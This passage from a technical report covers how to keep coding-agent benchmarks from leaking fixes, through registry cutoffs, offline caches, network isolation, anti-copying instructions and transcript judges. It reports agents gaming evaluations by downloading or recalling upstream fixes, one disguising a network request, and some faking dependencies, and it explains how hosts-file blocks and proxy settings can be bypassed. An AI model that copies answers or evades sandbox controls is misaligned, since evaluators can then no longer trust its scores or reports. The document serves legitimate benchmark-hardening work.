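The filter can be a setting in the installer or a rule in a proxy. An installer setting has the same weakness as a pin, because the agent can leave it out. A proxy has to filter the package files as well as the list of them. PyPI serves the list and the files from different hosts, so an agent that learned a file's address elsewhere could download it directly if the file host were open. No published run seems to show an agent doing this, but a proxy can prevent it by refusing any file that is not on the filtered list.

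### Date options in uv, pip and npm

The option for setting a cutoff date is `--exclude-newer` in uv and `--uploaded-prior-to` in pip, which followed uv's example (ichard26, 2026, *whats new in pip 26.0*). Given the date 2025-01-01, uv includes packages uploaded that day, while pip includes only those uploaded before the day began. pip also uses the local time zone if none is given. An operator who wants the same result from both tools should therefore give a full timestamp with a time zone.

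npm's `--before` option installs only versions that were available on or before a given date. The command fails if no such version satisfies a dependency.

Outside evaluation, these options are used to reproduce old installations and to delay adopting new releases in case an attacker has published a malicious one. Lee-W (2026), in *Add 4-day dependency cooldown to reduce supply chain risk*, proposes setting uv's cutoff to "4 days" for the second purpose. Because a relative cutoff advances each day, this setting would hide a fix for only four days after its release. An operator who finds a date filter already configured should check whether its cutoff is fixed or relative.

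Some services let an operator use a package registry as it stood on a chosen date, even if the installer has no date option. Posit provides dated addresses for R packages and for PyPI. The open-source proxy pypi-timemachine does the same for PyPI on the operator's own machine. For system packages, Debian keeps an archive of past states of its Linux distribution, going back to 2005. The operator points the package manager at a timestamp in the archive and tells it to ignore the expiry dates in the old index files. Debian's security updates have a separate address, which needs the same timestamp.

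### Choosing the cutoff

Suppose a project's base commit dates from 3 March 2021, the maintainers merge the fix on 20 March, and the first release with the fix appears on 12 April. A task builder makes the container on 8 May 2024, and an agent gets the task in October 2026.

| Cutoff | Is the fix on the registry? |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2021, base commit | No |
| 20 March 2021, merge | No, because no release contains it yet |
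| 12 April 2021, first release | Yes with uv, no with pip |
| 8 May 2024, container build | Yes, along with three years of later releases |

Any cutoff before 12 April hides the fix from an ordinary install, but the date of the base commit is the best choice. The operator can read it from the repository without looking up when the fix was merged or first released. It is also safe on Go's module proxy, where the fix may be available before any release. And it gives the agent the dependencies that the project's developers were using at the time.

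Setting the registry cutoff to the container's build date usually fails to hide the fix, because the build always comes after the merge and usually after the first release that includes the fix. This cutoff helps only when the task is so recent that its fix had not been released by the build date. The build date is convenient, though, because the operator already knows it and every package already in the container stays available.

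A registry cutoff at the base commit's date works badly in a container built from the live registry. If the commit is from 2021 and the image holds a 2024 version of a dependency, an agent that reinstalls the project's requirements may get the 2021 version instead, and tests that passed before may fail. The operator should use the same cutoff date for building the image and running the agent.

In *uv pip install --exclude-newer example*, Willison shows how to set the cutoff automatically. The tests for typing_extensions, a Python library, read the date of the latest commit from git and pass it to uv. In a repair task, this would give the date of the base commit until the agent made its own commit. The cutoff would then move to the current date and no longer exclude any existing releases. The operator should read the date once, before the run starts.

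### Backports, pre-releases and forks

Hiding every version numbered at or above the first release with the fix can leave the fix available, because maintainers often repair several release lines. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of the evidence that registries hold about who published a release, describes a case in semver, an npm package that compares version numbers. The project fixed a denial-of-service flaw in version 7.5.2 in June 2023, then backported the fix to the older 6.x line as version 6.3.1 in July. A rule that hid 7.5.2 and everything above it would leave 6.3.1 available, while a cutoff date in May 2023 would hide both.

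A date cutoff can fail to hide the fix when a task comes from a backport. Suppose a builder made a task from the change behind semver 6.3.1, which backported a fix from 7.5.2. If nobody had touched the 6.x branch for a long time, the base commit would be old and a cutoff at its date would hide 7.5.2. If the maintainers had committed something else to that branch in late June, the cutoff would fall after the original fix, and the agent could install 7.5.2 and copy the fix. Before using the base commit's date as the cutoff, a task builder should check whether another release line already had the fix by then.

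Pre-releases can expose the fix only if the cutoff is later than the base commit. Maintainers often publish a release candidate containing the fix before the final version, and a cutoff just before the final release leaves that candidate available. By default pip looks only for stable versions, but an agent can add `--pre` to include pre-releases. uv considers them automatically if it has rejected every stable version, which could happen when a cutoff removes all the stable versions of a young package.

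A fork is a copy of a project that other people develop separately, often under a new name. Rules about the target package's name don't cover a renamed fork, but a date cutoff does. The cutoff still allows a fork whose developers fixed the bug before the base commit, and using that fork is legitimate under the test proposed earlier.

A registry snapshot at the base commit generally gives the agent what an engineer could have installed that day, including releases from before a regression. With such a snapshot, the agent in the astropy run could still have downloaded version 4.3 if that version came out before the base commit.

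### Other registries and missing dates

A cutoff on PyPI doesn't affect other sources of the same library. Conda, a package manager popular in scientific computing, has its own collections, and Linux distributions package many Python libraries too. Each source needs its own cutoff or has to be blocked. Installing directly from a git repository also avoids the filter, so `pip install` can fetch today's code whatever the cutoff if a code host is accessible. In *Option to resolve at a fixed timestamp with pip-compile --exclude-newer YYYY-MM-DD*, the note that accompanied uv's original filter, konsti decided against extending the filter to git because git histories are "arbitrarily malleable", and recommended pinning commits instead.

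A snapshot also can't remove what the image already contains. In Jain's jq case, the newer program came with the container's operating system. To keep it out, the builder would have had to use a Debian snapshot, or something similar, when making the image.

PyPI reports an upload time for every file, but some registries don't, and a company's internal mirror may not pass the times on. According to its documentation, uv treats a file without an upload time as unavailable, while pip stops with an error. Neither response lets a later release into an evaluation, but both can make every install fail. *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip* (Choy, 2026) documents this problem for Artifactory, a package proxy that many companies use. Artifactory provides upload times only if an administrator has turned on a newer response format. An agent's failed installs on such a network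 may look like a lack of skill, so operators should test the filter with a package they know to be old enough.

### Blocking the target package at every version

A stricter rule blocks the target package altogether. This matches the rules of Ludwig and colleagues. It also solves the backport problem, because the agent can't download a release from any line. The agent loses little, since it already has the library's source code. The operator still has to consider packages that bundle a copy of the target. A rule that blocks only the name "requests" would miss the copy inside `pip`, whereas a date cutoff would also hide any `pip` release newer than the cutoff.

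Difficulties arise when another package requires the target. Pytest plugins require pytest, for example, and Sphinx requires requests. The install often works anyway, because the installer finds the copy that is already in the container and accepts it. There are at least three situations in which this fails:

- The other package needs a newer version of the target than the container has.
- The copy in the container reports the wrong version. A project that calculates its version from git tags may fall back to a placeholder such as 0.1 if the agent rebuilds it after somebody has deleted the tags. Liu and colleagues, unlike Zhao and colleagues, delete every tag along with the branches.
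- The installer has to compile the other package in a temporary environment, where it ignores packages that are already installed. If compiling requires the target, as many scientific packages require NumPy, it needs a fresh copy.

No benchmark appears to have counted such failures, so the evidence only shows how they can happen. Refusing a single release can break many installs, as happened with semver. pnpm, an alternative to npm, can refuse a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones. The maintainers had published semver 7.5.2 with a record of where they built it, but later published 6.3.1 without one, so pnpm refused 6.3.1 as a "possible package takeover". That refusal caused 29 of the 92 failed installs that *A Difference Without a Distinction* reports. It affected packages including the core of Babel, a widely used JavaScript compiler.

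uv has a setting that avoids part of the problem. If the operator excludes a package, Astral explains, uv leaves it out even when another package requests it. A plugin would then install without pytest and use the copy in the repository when it runs. But uv no longer checks that the two versions are compatible, so a mismatch appears only when the tests run. The agent can also change this setting, so the proxy still has to refuse the target package.

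### Old packages in newer containers

Pins and snapshots both put old packages into a container that may have a newer interpreter. A library release from 2019 has no prebuilt wheel for a Python version from 2023, so the installer has to compile the source, which may not work with the newer Python or a current compiler. The installer may not detect the problem beforehand, because the maintainers could not have declared a conflict with a Python version that did not exist. Even if they did set an upper limit, uv ignores it. Astral says installers that respect such limits tend to go back to an even older release, from before the maintainers added the limit.

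Upload times can make this worse because each file has its own. If maintainers add a wheel for a new Python version to an old release after the cutoff, the cutoff hides that wheel and leaves only the source distribution for that Python version.

*VulnBump* gives a rough idea of how often old projects fail to install. It tried 767 candidate projects, many at old commits, in containers with Java 17, Node 20 or Python 3.11, and could not install all the dependencies for 259 of them, about a third. The causes included mismatched lockfiles and Python versions, but also private registries that outsiders could not reach, so the share due to age alone must be smaller.

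An upgrade can also fail because the project's environment is too old. When a script applied the recommended upgrade to each of the benchmark's 307 tasks, it failed on 163. In 26 of these, the fixed release needed a newer Python than the project used, and in three the dependencies needed a newer compiler. Using an interpreter from the same period as the base commit avoids most of these problems, so there is good reason to pin the interpreter along with the packages.

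### Withdrawn releases and unpinned build tools

Maintainers sometimes withdraw a release from PyPI by yanking or deleting it. Installers skip a yanked release unless someone requests that exact version, so a pin to it still works, but a pin to a deleted release fails. *VulnBump* lists a package that had disappeared from PyPI among the causes of its failures. A mirror that stored its own copy can still supply a deleted file, but a filter on the live registry cannot. The filter also uses today's yank status, which may differ from the status on the cutoff date.

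Build tools cause failures that are harder to anticipate. An installer that compiles a package first downloads the package's build tools, which a project's lockfile often doesn't cover. Astral notes that its installer uv always uses the latest versions of these tools, even when set to prefer the lowest versions of everything else. In July 2023, a new major version of Cython, which turns Python-like code into C, made it impossible to compile PyYAML 5.4.1, a package that reads configuration files. Projects that had pinned that version and needed to compile it failed to install, although their own files had not changed.

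A snapshot enforced by a proxy prevents this because the build tools come through the same proxy, with the same cutoff. With pins alone, the operator needs a second list for the build tools. Pip has supported such a list since version 25.3, as ichard26 notes.

### Missing security fixes

A snapshot hides security fixes along with all other later releases. The 43 repositories in *VulnBump* had a median of 32 known vulnerabilities, though *VulnBump* selected them partly because they had known vulnerabilities. Outdated packages usually matter little in a container that exists for one run and holds no real data. They matter more if the agent's code is used afterwards, or if the harness includes a tool that requires current versions.

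*YUL* (2026) describes a tool that compares each dependency a coding agent adds with the latest release on the registry and blocks anything that excludes that release. For example, it rejects NumPy 1.26.4 when the latest release is 2.5.4. This policy is the opposite of a snapshot's, and with access to the live registry, the tool would reject many of the versions that a project from 2021 needs. If it queried the snapshot proxy instead, it would presumably treat the newest release before the cutoff as the latest, and the two controls could work together.

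### Tasks that need a later release

A registry snapshot with a cutoff at the base commit would make a task impossible if its only safe release came later. This could affect *VulnBump*, where the release that repairs the vulnerable dependency may have appeared after the base commit. A script that only applied the recommended version, without a model, passed 46.9% of the tasks, so nearly half needed only the newer release.

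An operator can set a separate cutoff for a single package, either in uv or through a proxy. In an upgrade task, the vulnerable dependency would be exempt from the general cutoff. In a repair task, the operator could set an early cutoff for the target package and a later one for everything else. That avoids many of the failures with old packages, but it weakens the protection, since a later release of another package may include a copy of the target.

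An ordinary repair can also need a newer dependency, for instance when the maintainers' fix calls a function that another library had just added. The task builder can find these cases by applying the reference patch behind the same proxy and running the tests. If the tests fail, the cutoff is too early for that task.

The grader may also need the registry, because a patch can change the dependency list. For SWE-Bench Pro, Liu and colleagues provide a package proxy during grading, citing Go's dependency file as an example. That proxy should have the same cutoff as the agent's, or the grader could install a later release that the patch added as a dependency but the agent could not download.

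## Offline package caches and closed networks

A registry snapshot still needs a registry connection and a proxy to filter it. An operator can instead build the container with every package the task needs, then disconnect it from the network before the agent starts. The agent can still reinstall those packages and run the tests, but it can't contact a registry or a code host.

### Filling the cache

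The packages go into an offline package cache, a local store from which the installer works without a network. The builder prepares it in five steps:

1. Check out the base commit and resolve the full set of dependencies, preferably with a cutoff at the date of that commit.
2. Download all of them, along with the tools that compile or install them.
3. Store the files in the form that the language's installer expects.
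4. Configure the installer to use the store and not to look for a registry.
5. Disconnect the container, reinstall the project from the store and run its tests.

| Language | Command that fills the store | Offline setting |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `pip wheel -r requirements.txt -w /wheels` | `--no-index --find-links /wheels` |
| JavaScript | `npm ci` | `npm ci --offline` |
| Go | `go mod download` | `GOPROXY=off` |
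| Java (Maven) | `mvn dependency:go-offline` | `mvn -o` |
| Rust | `cargo fetch` | `cargo build --offline` |

The offline settings only stop the installer from waiting for a registry it cannot reach. An agent can change them, so they do not replace disconnecting the container from the network.

The commands that fill the store often miss something. Maven chooses the component that runs the tests only when the tests start, so its download command can miss it. If an agent reinstalls a Python project, pip may look in the wheel folder for the project's build tools, which `pip wheel` doesn't save there. Go may try to download a newer version of itself if the project's configuration requires one. The offline test run in step 5 should reveal most of these gaps.

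The cache should also include any library that the reference patch adds to the project, so that an agent that chooses the same approach can install it. But an unused library in the cache is a hint about the fix, and only agents that search the cache will find it. The builder can give every agent the same hint by naming the library in the task description.

### Keeping the fix out of the cache

A closed network offers no protection if the cache contains a newer copy of the target package. The accidental upgrade described earlier can put one there. If the builder of a pytest task downloads a pytest plugin from the live registry, pip also adds a recent pytest wheel to the cache. The agent can then unzip the wheel and read the fix without network access.

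The builder can avoid this by making a wheel from the base commit and storing it as the only copy of the target package. Plugins that accept that version will still install, and the wheel contains only code the agent already has.

The builder must make this wheel before applying the reference patch to check the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that building a project with the patch applied can leave traces of the solution in the container. Xiaomi's team removes build logs, test outputs, leftover patches, and any binaries or bytecode from the project. It also cleans caches that may contain the solution, including those outside the repository, but keeps the third-party packages needed to rebuild the project offline.

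Sharing one cache among many tasks would save disk space but can make the fix available to the agent again. Pytest is the target package in some SWE-bench tasks and runs the tests in many others. Requests is another target, and Sphinx depends on it. A cache for the whole benchmark would therefore hold several versions of both, including versions with the fixes. Each task needs its own cache, or a view of the shared one that leaves out other versions of its target.

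Xiaomi used a dedicated agent to search for leftovers, and the results show how hard it is to list every leak in advance. The agent started from known examples, such as solutions in caches, and found many routes that the existing clean-up had missed. The team fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment, though a more capable model might still find one.

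### How much of the network to close

The published designs range from blocking one website to leaving a single address open.

| Design | What the agent's commands can reach | Can the agent download a newer release of the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Everything except GitHub | Yes |
| *VulnBump* | Everything except GitHub and some mirrors | Yes |
| Jain | Listed package registries | Yes, unless the proxy also filters versions |
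| Liu and colleagues | A package proxy and the connection to the trainer | Yes, unless the proxy also filters versions |
| Dan and colleagues | The model's address | No |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Not specified in detail | No, if the isolation works as intended |

A block-list bars the agent from listed addresses and leaves the rest of the internet open. Adams and colleagues found that blocking GitHub was effective for the SWE-bench family, whose tasks they consider the most vulnerable to direct searches there. But some of their agents looked elsewhere. Dan and colleagues report that the separate revision by Zheng, Shang and colleagues also blocks a list of domains. Such a list is never complete for public projects, because anyone can host another copy.

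A short blocklist can be enough for private code. After Rajendhran blocked GitHub's domains and cleaned the git history, he reran his company's benchmark and found no reference in the logs to the merged commits or to anything later than the starting point. His tasks came from the company's own codebase, so the agents probably had no package release or public mirror to find.

An allow-list instead denies every connection except those on the list. In Jain's stricter harness, a proxy lets agents install dependencies from a list of package registries and blocks everything else. He calls this a "best-effort" control and doesn't discuss newer releases of the target package, which an open registry can still supply.

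Liu and colleagues use an authenticated package proxy that serves only their containers. This keeps outsiders out but doesn't restrict the agent, which works inside one of those containers. They ran a Qwen model on SWE-Bench Pro for 60 trials under open conditions and 60 under restricted ones. The agent fetched source code over the network in seven of the open trials, and their audit found no cheating of any kind in the restricted trials. The model evidently didn't exploit the proxy in that small sample, but another model might.

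Dan and colleagues also leave out the registries. While the agent works, its container can reach only the model's address. Harnesses such as Claude Code often run inside the container and can't work without that connection. If the harness runs outside and only sends commands in, the container needs no network access.

With no registry available, there is no need to filter package versions. Working offline also seems to be a small handicap on these tasks, because at least one frontier system could solve each of the 642 under these rules. But Dan and colleagues had already discarded 89 tasks from the benchmark and rewritten many instructions, so an unrevised collection might contain more tasks that agents can't solve offline.

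*MiMo-V2.6* is unusual in stating that its isolation should keep agents away from "alternative package versions" as well as upstream fixes. It doesn't explain how the containers enforce this, but dependencies are kept for offline rebuilding, which suggests that the agents have no registry access.

For ordinary repair tasks, the best of these designs is a tested package cache with network access limited to the model's address. Registry access helps when an agent needs a debugging tool missing from the cache, but it requires a proxy that blocks later releases of the software under repair. None of the descriptions above includes such a rule.

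### VulnBump's open registries

*VulnBump* could not block access to package registries, because its tasks require installing newer packages. The benchmark comes from Snyk, a company that sells software for finding and fixing vulnerable dependencies. In each of its 307 tasks, an agent must upgrade one package in a real project. The result passes if, in a fresh container, the dependencies install, a new scan no longer finds the targeted vulnerabilities, the project builds, and every test that passed before still passes.

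Snyk compared three agents built on the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Snyk's own agent passed 90.2% of the tasks. Claude Code passed 77.5% when it had Snyk's scan and recommended version, and 59.6% when it had neither. Without them, the agent had to find a safe version itself, for instance in a public vulnerability database, so it needed the web as well as the registries.

The designers therefore left most of the web open, including changelogs and migration guides outside GitHub, but blocked GitHub and three services that serve files from it, jsDelivr, raw.githack and Sourcegraph. They also gave each agent only one commit of the project's history. For Claude Code, they removed GitHub's command-line tool from the environment and applied matching restrictions to the agent's page-fetching tool.

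An agent can still copy the answer from the registries. About 25 of the 43 projects are published libraries, and a later release of such a library may show how its maintainers did the same upgrade. The release's metadata lists the dependency versions they chose, and its source shows how they adapted the code. A proxy could block the project's own package while serving everything else. This should rarely interfere with the agent's work, because the agent already has the project's code.

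Nobody can now check whether agents used this route, because Snyk did not keep Claude Code's transcripts. Any copying probably helped Claude Code more than Snyk's agent, which had no web tool and was told not to fetch fixes, so copying would have narrowed Snyk's lead. Leakage therefore casts less doubt on the order of the three agents than on their absolute scores. The designers plan to tighten network controls and save transcripts in a later run.

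### Enforcing the rule outside the container

*VulnBump* enforces its block through the hosts file, a list inside the container that maps site names to numerical addresses. Mapping `github.com` to an address with no server behind it makes an ordinary download fail. The agent can get around this without editing the file, either by connecting directly to a known numerical address or by looking up the name through an encrypted web service that bypasses the file. *VulnBump* acknowledges both weaknesses, along with web archives, extracts in search results, and mirrors missing from the list.

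Proxy settings are even weaker, because an agent can remove them. Liu and colleagues therefore enforce the limit in the network, where a forbidden connection fails whether it comes from pip, `curl` or a script the agent wrote.

Their rules also block the metadata service, an internal address where cloud machines can get settings and sometimes credentials. An agent with those credentials might use other services in the same cloud account. At the start of every run, the container tries to connect to three such addresses, and the run fails if any of them responds.

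This check tests directly whether the set-up worked. The team once trained for 240 steps before a similar check showed that its git clean-up was missing. A repair benchmark could add a second check, in which the container tries to download the first release that contains the fix. If the download succeeds, the operator should stop the run.

A rule outside the container can still allow too much. Many websites share IP addresses on content-delivery networks, so allowing one address may open several sites. Filtering by name can also fail, because a program can misstate the name of the site it is contacting. The Gemini model described earlier, which disguised its request, tried something similar. A relay that forwards all traffic to one fixed destination would avoid both problems, because the agent's request could not change where it goes.

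Closed networks also complicate the harness, because a proxy that inspects encrypted traffic presents its own certificate. Every tool in the container has to accept that certificate, or downloads and calls to the model will fail. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the CodeArts Model Team describes a framework that configures proxies and certificates in the same way for every agent, which the team considers essential for reproducing runs in "restricted-network environments".

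None of these rules stops provider-side search, because it uses the connection to the model. Dan and colleagues turned off Claude Code's web tools and Codex's hosted search separately. *VulnBump* left web search on, so its restrictions on fetching pages did not cover extracts in the search results. Liu and colleagues did not have this problem, because they ran the model on their own servers and gave it only a shell and an editing tool.

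### Setup and grading

When Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, they found that the benchmark software still needed it to install dependencies, both when setting up the agent and when grading. A block that lasts for the container's whole life can therefore break a run before the agent starts or after it finishes.

Dan and colleagues solve this by changing the network rules between phases. The network is open during setup, closed to everything but the model while the agent works, and open again for grading. They reopen it because 32 of the 642 tasks download dependencies while the tests run.

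Setup can fail on old images even with an open network. Two of the harnesses that Dan and colleagues compared failed to install on some images, because the images either lacked a recent C++ library or used Debian 11, whose package sources had reached end of life. The team added the missing system packages and used the same patched images for every harness.

If the network is open during grading, a patch could in theory include code that downloads a newer release of the library when the tests start, because the grading script runs the agent's patched code. A fresh container would not prevent this, although a reviewer who read the patch should notice the download. Closing the network during grading prevents it but makes some tasks impossible to grade.

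Liu and colleagues accepted that drawback. Nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that need the internet, so even the reference patch fails offline. Some of these tests send files or login details to httpbin.org, a public site for testing web requests. Others post to a site for sharing text or check that live links work. The team identified the tasks by comparing runs with and without network access. Agents solved each task with access, but every offline attempt timed out.

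Liu and colleagues excluded these nine tasks, along with eight that had other defects, and calculated scores on the remaining 483. Counting the nine as failures would have lowered one model's score from 62.0% to about 60.9%. A builder could probably keep some of the nine by running a local copy of httpbin, which is open source.

### Missing packages and task descriptions

Some projects download more than their listed dependencies. Many Java projects include the Gradle wrapper, a script that fetches the right version of the build tool Gradle when a developer first runs it. *VulnBump* blocks GitHub, so it puts the Gradle files into the containers beforehand.

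*VulnBump* exempted two projects from the block in the hosts file because they fetch other material from GitHub during setup. For those projects, only the restrictions on Claude Code's fetch tool applied, so a shell command could still reach GitHub. Each project in the benchmark contributes between 1 and 46 tasks, so the exemption could affect from two tasks to several dozen. Allowing access to GitHub during setup and blocking it before the agent started might have made the exemption unnecessary.

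Dan and colleagues found that one image's offline cache was missing a Go module, which they now download during grading. This corrects the grade, but the agent still can't use the module while testing its work. Missing packages also led to the faked dependencies described earlier, which they found in three of Gemini's tasks and in runs by Opus 5 and a model called Inkling.

Agents also need to be told about the restrictions. Dan and colleagues edited five task descriptions to include facts about the environment, such as the lack of a network or the exact version of a dependency. Without that information, an agent may spend much of its time retrying downloads, or write code for a library version that the container doesn't have.

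The task description itself may depend on the internet. Developers often link to earlier discussions, error logs or example files in an issue instead of copying the contents. An issue about a drawing library may show the fault only in a screenshot stored on the code host. An agent in a closed container can see the image's address but can't open the image.

The builder can save this material with the task, but should check it first. A screenshot of the fault is part of the original report, but a linked discussion may have since gained an explanation of the fix. The safest copy predates the first commit of the fix, the same cutoff SWE-bench applies to comments. If no such copy exists, the builder can describe the missing information in the task text or discard the task.

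### Tasks that need a download by design

Some tasks cannot work in a closed container without changes. Adams and colleagues say they cannot block the web for every benchmark because many of those they run need files or online services. They give the example of the *Zork I* task described earlier, which requires the agent to download a video from YouTube.

If a task needs only a fixed file, the builder can put that file in the container. With the video in the container, the agent could extract the moves without access to the speedrunning site where one agent looked for them. The task would no longer test whether the agent can download a video, but downloading is a small part of it. If the download matters, an allow-list could permit only YouTube, though other videos or their descriptions might also contain the moves.

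Online services are harder to replace, because the agent's actions can change what they return. For its training tasks on office work, Xiaomi's team builds local imitations of the software that reproduce its supported operations, output formats and error messages. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this avoids network variability and service limits, and lets the team start every run from the same state. Each imitation takes extra work to build, and an agent may learn to rely on details that differ from the original.

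## Instructions, transcript judges and reward penalties

Cutting off network access stops agents from downloading the fix, but not from trying to. Ludwig and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without network access. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted at least one shortcut in 90.1% of runs with access and 91.0% without it. When they added an instruction to work out the solution independently, those shares fell to 13.8% and 13.2%.

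A failed attempt to fetch the published fix leaves the score valid, but an agent that habitually looks for the fix will find it whenever an operator forgets to block a route. So evaluators and developers also use instructions, transcript judges and reward penalties to discourage the habit or catch it.

### Three models under four conditions

Ludwig and colleagues tested three open-weight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual and on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks. Each model attempted each task three times in each of four conditions. All runs used the mini-swe-agent harness and containers without later commits. Three judge models read every trajectory, and the majority verdict counted. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Multilingual as shares of all runs.

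| Model | Prompt | Network | Shortcut attempted | Shortcut helped | Task passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Default | Open | 60.7% | 43.8% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Default | Closed | 58.7% | 25.2% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Instruction added | Open | 14.2% | 6.0% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Instruction added | Closed | 13.7% | 6.1% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Default | Open | 84.7% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
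| GLM-5.3-Flash | Default | Closed | 83.3% | 23.9% | 75.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Instruction added | Open | 9.8% | 4.2% | 75.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Instruction added | Closed | 9.4% | 4.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Default | Open | 90.1% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Default | Closed | 91.0% | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Instruction added | Open | 13.8% | 8.9% | 76.9% |
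| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Instruction added | Closed | 13.2% | 8.7% | 79.0% |

With the network closed, the judges found no run in which upstream material had helped. Nearly all the shortcuts that still worked came from memory. For the Qwen model, memory helped in 20.7% of runs with the network open and 33.9% with it closed, so the agent apparently relied more on memory when it couldn't download the fix. It also searched the local git history and the disk more often, almost always without success.

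The steady attempt rate is not very surprising, because the default prompt doesn't mention the network. An agent learns that the network is closed by trying to use it, and a single failed download makes the run count as an attempt.

The instruction removed about as much score inflation as closing the network did. With the network open, it lowered the Qwen model's score from 89.6% to 76.9%, the same score the model reached with the default prompt and the network closed. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 75.3% with the instruction and an open network, and 75.1% with the default prompt and a closed network. With the instruction in place, closing the network changed no model's pass rate by more than about two points.

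On DeepSWE, the instruction similarly reduced shortcut attempts, from between 55.5% and 89.1% of runs to between 0.9% and 10.3%. But under the default prompt with the network open, shortcuts had helped in only 6.2% to 17.4% of cases. The title of the paper that introduced DeepSWE describes its tasks as "original", so many of them probably have no published fix to find. Because shortcuts had inflated pass rates little, the instruction changed those rates by between −5.6 and +4.7 points, and some of that is chance, with 339 runs per condition.

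### What an instruction can change

The added text instructs the agent to write an original solution based only on the current state of the repository. It prohibits actions including cloning the upstream project, installing it as a package, reading later commits, searching installed packages for its code and recalling that code from memory. The ban applies even when the agent is only checking its own work, and the text warns that the evaluator will discard any solution from an agent that breaks these rules.

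Once the prompt includes this list, an evaluator can no longer excuse an agent for downloading a newer release by saying the task was unclear. Ludwig and colleagues tested the text only as a whole, so nobody knows whether the list, the warning or the request for originality had the most effect.

The shorter instruction that Adams and colleagues used at Poolside had a weaker effect, reducing the behaviour without ending it. It forbids copying online solutions or copying from other branches, tags or logs. They tried it on SWE-Bench Pro with a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of a model) that was especially prone to reward hacking. They give no figure because they still needed a reliable judge to measure the behaviour. They also mention in the post that the team behind Harbor, an evaluation harness, saw drastic drops on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from a similar instruction.

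Either the wording or the model may explain the difference. A model that has learned in training to copy fixes may keep doing so even when the prompt forbids it. If an evaluator leaves the network open and relies on the prompt, a model that ignores the instruction can score higher than an equally skilled one that follows it. It is safer to close the network and also include the instruction. Ludwig and colleagues likewise say that prompts cannot replace isolation.

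Memory is the one source that a closed network cannot block, so an instruction should be most useful there. With the network closed, the instruction reduced the share of Qwen runs in which memory helped from 33.9% to 8.7%, but the pass rate unexpectedly rose from 76.9% to 79.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the same pattern on DeepSWE, where the share fell from 24.0% to 0.9% and the pass rate rose from 40.1% to 44.8%.

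If many passes had depended on recalled code, suppressing it should have reduced the number of passes. Perhaps few passes depended on it, or perhaps the agents kept using what they remembered and stopped mentioning it. The judges identify recall mainly from statements in the agent's reasoning, such as a claim to have seen a file before, so they would miss an agent that wrote the same code without comment.

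### Where the habit comes from

Gui tested whether agents search for the fix on unfamiliar tasks where no search can succeed. He ran nine models three times on each of 20 tasks from a private collection, based on the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. All the models used the same harness, with a closed network and a git history cleaned of later commits. The agents could read files but not edit them, so each run ended in a proposed plan.

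Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash triggered at least one of Gui's flags on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so only on the build-script task, where package queries were routine. No model searched on two of the 20 tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a list. Gui concludes that difficulty prompts models to search. He measures difficulty by how much results varied between runs. This measure is imperfect because a task that every run fails shows no variation, but the two tasks on which no model searched were plainly easy.

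The experiment is good evidence that the habit persists where it brings no benefit. All the models ran in the same harness, so the differences between them must come mostly from the models themselves. But the experiment cannot show how they acquired the habit, so Gui's view that they learned it in leaky training environments is an interpretation.

There are at least three other possible sources:

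- **Imitation.** Developers often train a model to imitate example runs before reinforcement learning begins. Wang (2026) used a small test environment called Countdown-Code and found that open-weight models can pick up reward hacking at this stage if even a small fraction of the examples contain it. A model could therefore learn to fetch fixes from another model's runs without ever having earned a reward for it.
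- **Ordinary engineering.** Public text contains many accounts of developers checking whether a newer version fixes their bug, and a model may simply do the same.
- **Knowledge of benchmarks.** On a Linux task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that "it's a benchmark setup, often they clone the repo at base commit" and then looked for leftover commits. The model could have learned this from papers about SWE-bench as easily as from its own training.

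A direct test would be to train some copies of a model in environments that leak the fix and others in sealed ones, then compare how often each copy searches for the fix in a closed container. The closest evidence is the weekend jump in Poolside's training run, which shows that rewards can strengthen the searching habit in one model and makes Gui's explanation plausible for the other models.

Gui interprets his result for Claude Opus 4.8 too confidently. The model triggered only the routine flag on the build-script task, and he infers that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. In an audit for Cursor, Jain found that the same model copied a fix from the web in 57% of runs. Jain ran the model at maximum effort, with an open network and a task that allowed editing, so the absence of searches in Gui's 60 runs may reflect his test conditions as much as the model.

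### How transcript judges work

A transcript judge is a language model that reads an agent's trajectory and decides whether the agent took the answer. Ludwig and colleagues gave their judges the repository's name, the base commit and the full log of reasoning, commands and output. For each source of material, a judge decided whether the agent had tried to use it and whether the source had helped. The judges could not compare the agent's code with the reference patch because their prompt did not include the patch.

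The judges were the same three models as the agents, so one of the three votes on every run came from the model that had produced it. Majority voting limits the effect of any bias a model has toward its own runs, but it wouldn't correct for problems that all three models miss.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe a more elaborate procedure from Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. They applied it to 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks:

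1. A script searches the trajectory for signs of trouble, such as contact with outside hosts. If it finds suspicious git commands, it also compares their output with the submitted solution.
2. A first judge reads the trajectory, the script's findings, the test results and the submission. It labels the pass as legitimate, unearned or a violation.
3. A second judge argues the opposite case. If the first verdict was "legitimate", the second judge looks for a violation without seeing that verdict. Otherwise it sees the first judge's reasons and checks whether the evidence supports them.
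4. If the two disagree, a different model decides. This changed 7.9% of cases.

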